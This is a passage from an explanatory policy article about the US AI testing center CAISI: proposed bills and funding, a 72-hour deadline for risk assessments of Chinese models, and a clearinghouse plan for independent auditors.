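A confidentiality clause could widen the gap between what CAISI publishes on Chinese models and on American ones. Under the clause, the center couldn't release information provided by a company unless that company consented. If this covers test results, American developers could block unflattering reports. The Chinese developer Z.ai couldn't, because CAISI doesn't need its cooperation.

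The bill would also leave the center's conflicting roles in place, since one of its listed activities is to support continued American leadership in AI.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The law would expire after five years, so the center would probably lose its legal basis before the last of those fiscal years ended.

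The bill's $20 million is twice CAISI's current appropriation but about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources gave a different explanation, that House rules capped the figure at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. These experts could earn up to the vice president's salary, far less than AI companies offer leading researchers.

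OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reports. More taxpayer money would let the center test more developers' models and run larger studies, but it wouldn't stop the White House from firing a director or withholding a report. OpenAI also has an interest in the request, because CAISI tests its products and has helped it find flaws in them. The request may still have merit, but a company may prefer a well-funded voluntary testing program to a regulator.

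### A bigger role or a new home

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would establish CAISI in law with $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Transformer adds that it would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice.

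The draft would strengthen CAISI's authority more than the narrower bill, but it would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which most Democrats found too sweeping. By July, Transformer thought the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Lawmakers have tried to pass parts of it separately, including through a bill on audits and transparency reports described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

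Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Energy looks the most suitable, since it has supercomputers and national security experience. Defense would be an awkward choice because CAISI needs Anthropic's cooperation. CAISI would face less pressure to promote American products in either department, but both keep much of their work secret, so a move could make its results harder to see.

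Support for AI legislation may be growing. On 19 November, House members formed an AI safety caucus that plans to promote bipartisan bills. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

### Risk assessments within 72 hours

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. None of CAISI's evaluations has come close:

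| Model | Days from release to publication |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | at least 30 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 (from its announcement) |

The department had published the first three assessments when Remler's report appeared in June. The report describes the department's assessments as weeks or months late, which is true of the first two but a harsh description of the V4 Pro assessment.

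According to Remler, the delays continued after the technical analysis was complete. A deadline would be a good remedy and would also expose suppression, because anyone could see on the fourth day that a report was missing. But it wouldn't be enough by itself, since the GLM-5.2 assessment would have taken 22 days even without the nine-day wait before publication.

The workload would also be far larger. If each of the seven developers released one major model every three months, CAISI would have to complete 28 assessments a year, compared with the six it published in the year to September 2026. Releases also tend to come close together, as when Z.ai, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new models within a few weeks around the Lunar New Year in 2026. CAISI would need enough staff and computing power for the busiest week, and much of that capacity would be used less in quieter months.

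Faster testing is also less accurate. Even a week was enough time for only some of the usual tests on Kimi K3. Three days might be enough to check whether a model refuses malicious requests and to run a few hacking tasks, but not to measure how far it trails the best American models. A short preliminary notice within 72 hours and a full report some weeks later would keep most of the benefit of speed. The notice would have to list the tests not yet done, or readers might take a lack of biology results as a sign that the model poses little biological risk.

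An easier step would be for CAISI to keep a public list of the Chinese models it has finished testing, without the results. This would take almost no staff time and would let Congress see how many reports officials were holding back.

### Auditors that developers don't choose

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations as a way to make testing less dependent on any one office. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh point out that developers either evaluate their own models or choose the firms that do. A firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

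Under the plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to models. Developers that joined would pay fees into the system instead of hiring an auditor themselves, so an auditor that reported a serious flaw would be less likely to lose its next job.

Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private auditors partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions that, in their view, weaken the independence of federal agencies. One decision, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. After that decision, a law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal might not survive in court. Private auditors would be harder for the White House to control, although a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which firms it accredited.

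Developers would pay much of the cost, which makes the plan attractive to a Congress that gives CAISI $10 million. But joining would be optional, so the companies that most needed an audit could decline, and the clearinghouse would lose income if its auditors became unpopular.

The plan would do little to help test Chinese models. Z.ai and Moonshot have no obvious reason to pay an American clearinghouse for an audit. Accredited firms could still download and test the two companies' open-weight models, but the government or someone else would have to pay for the work.
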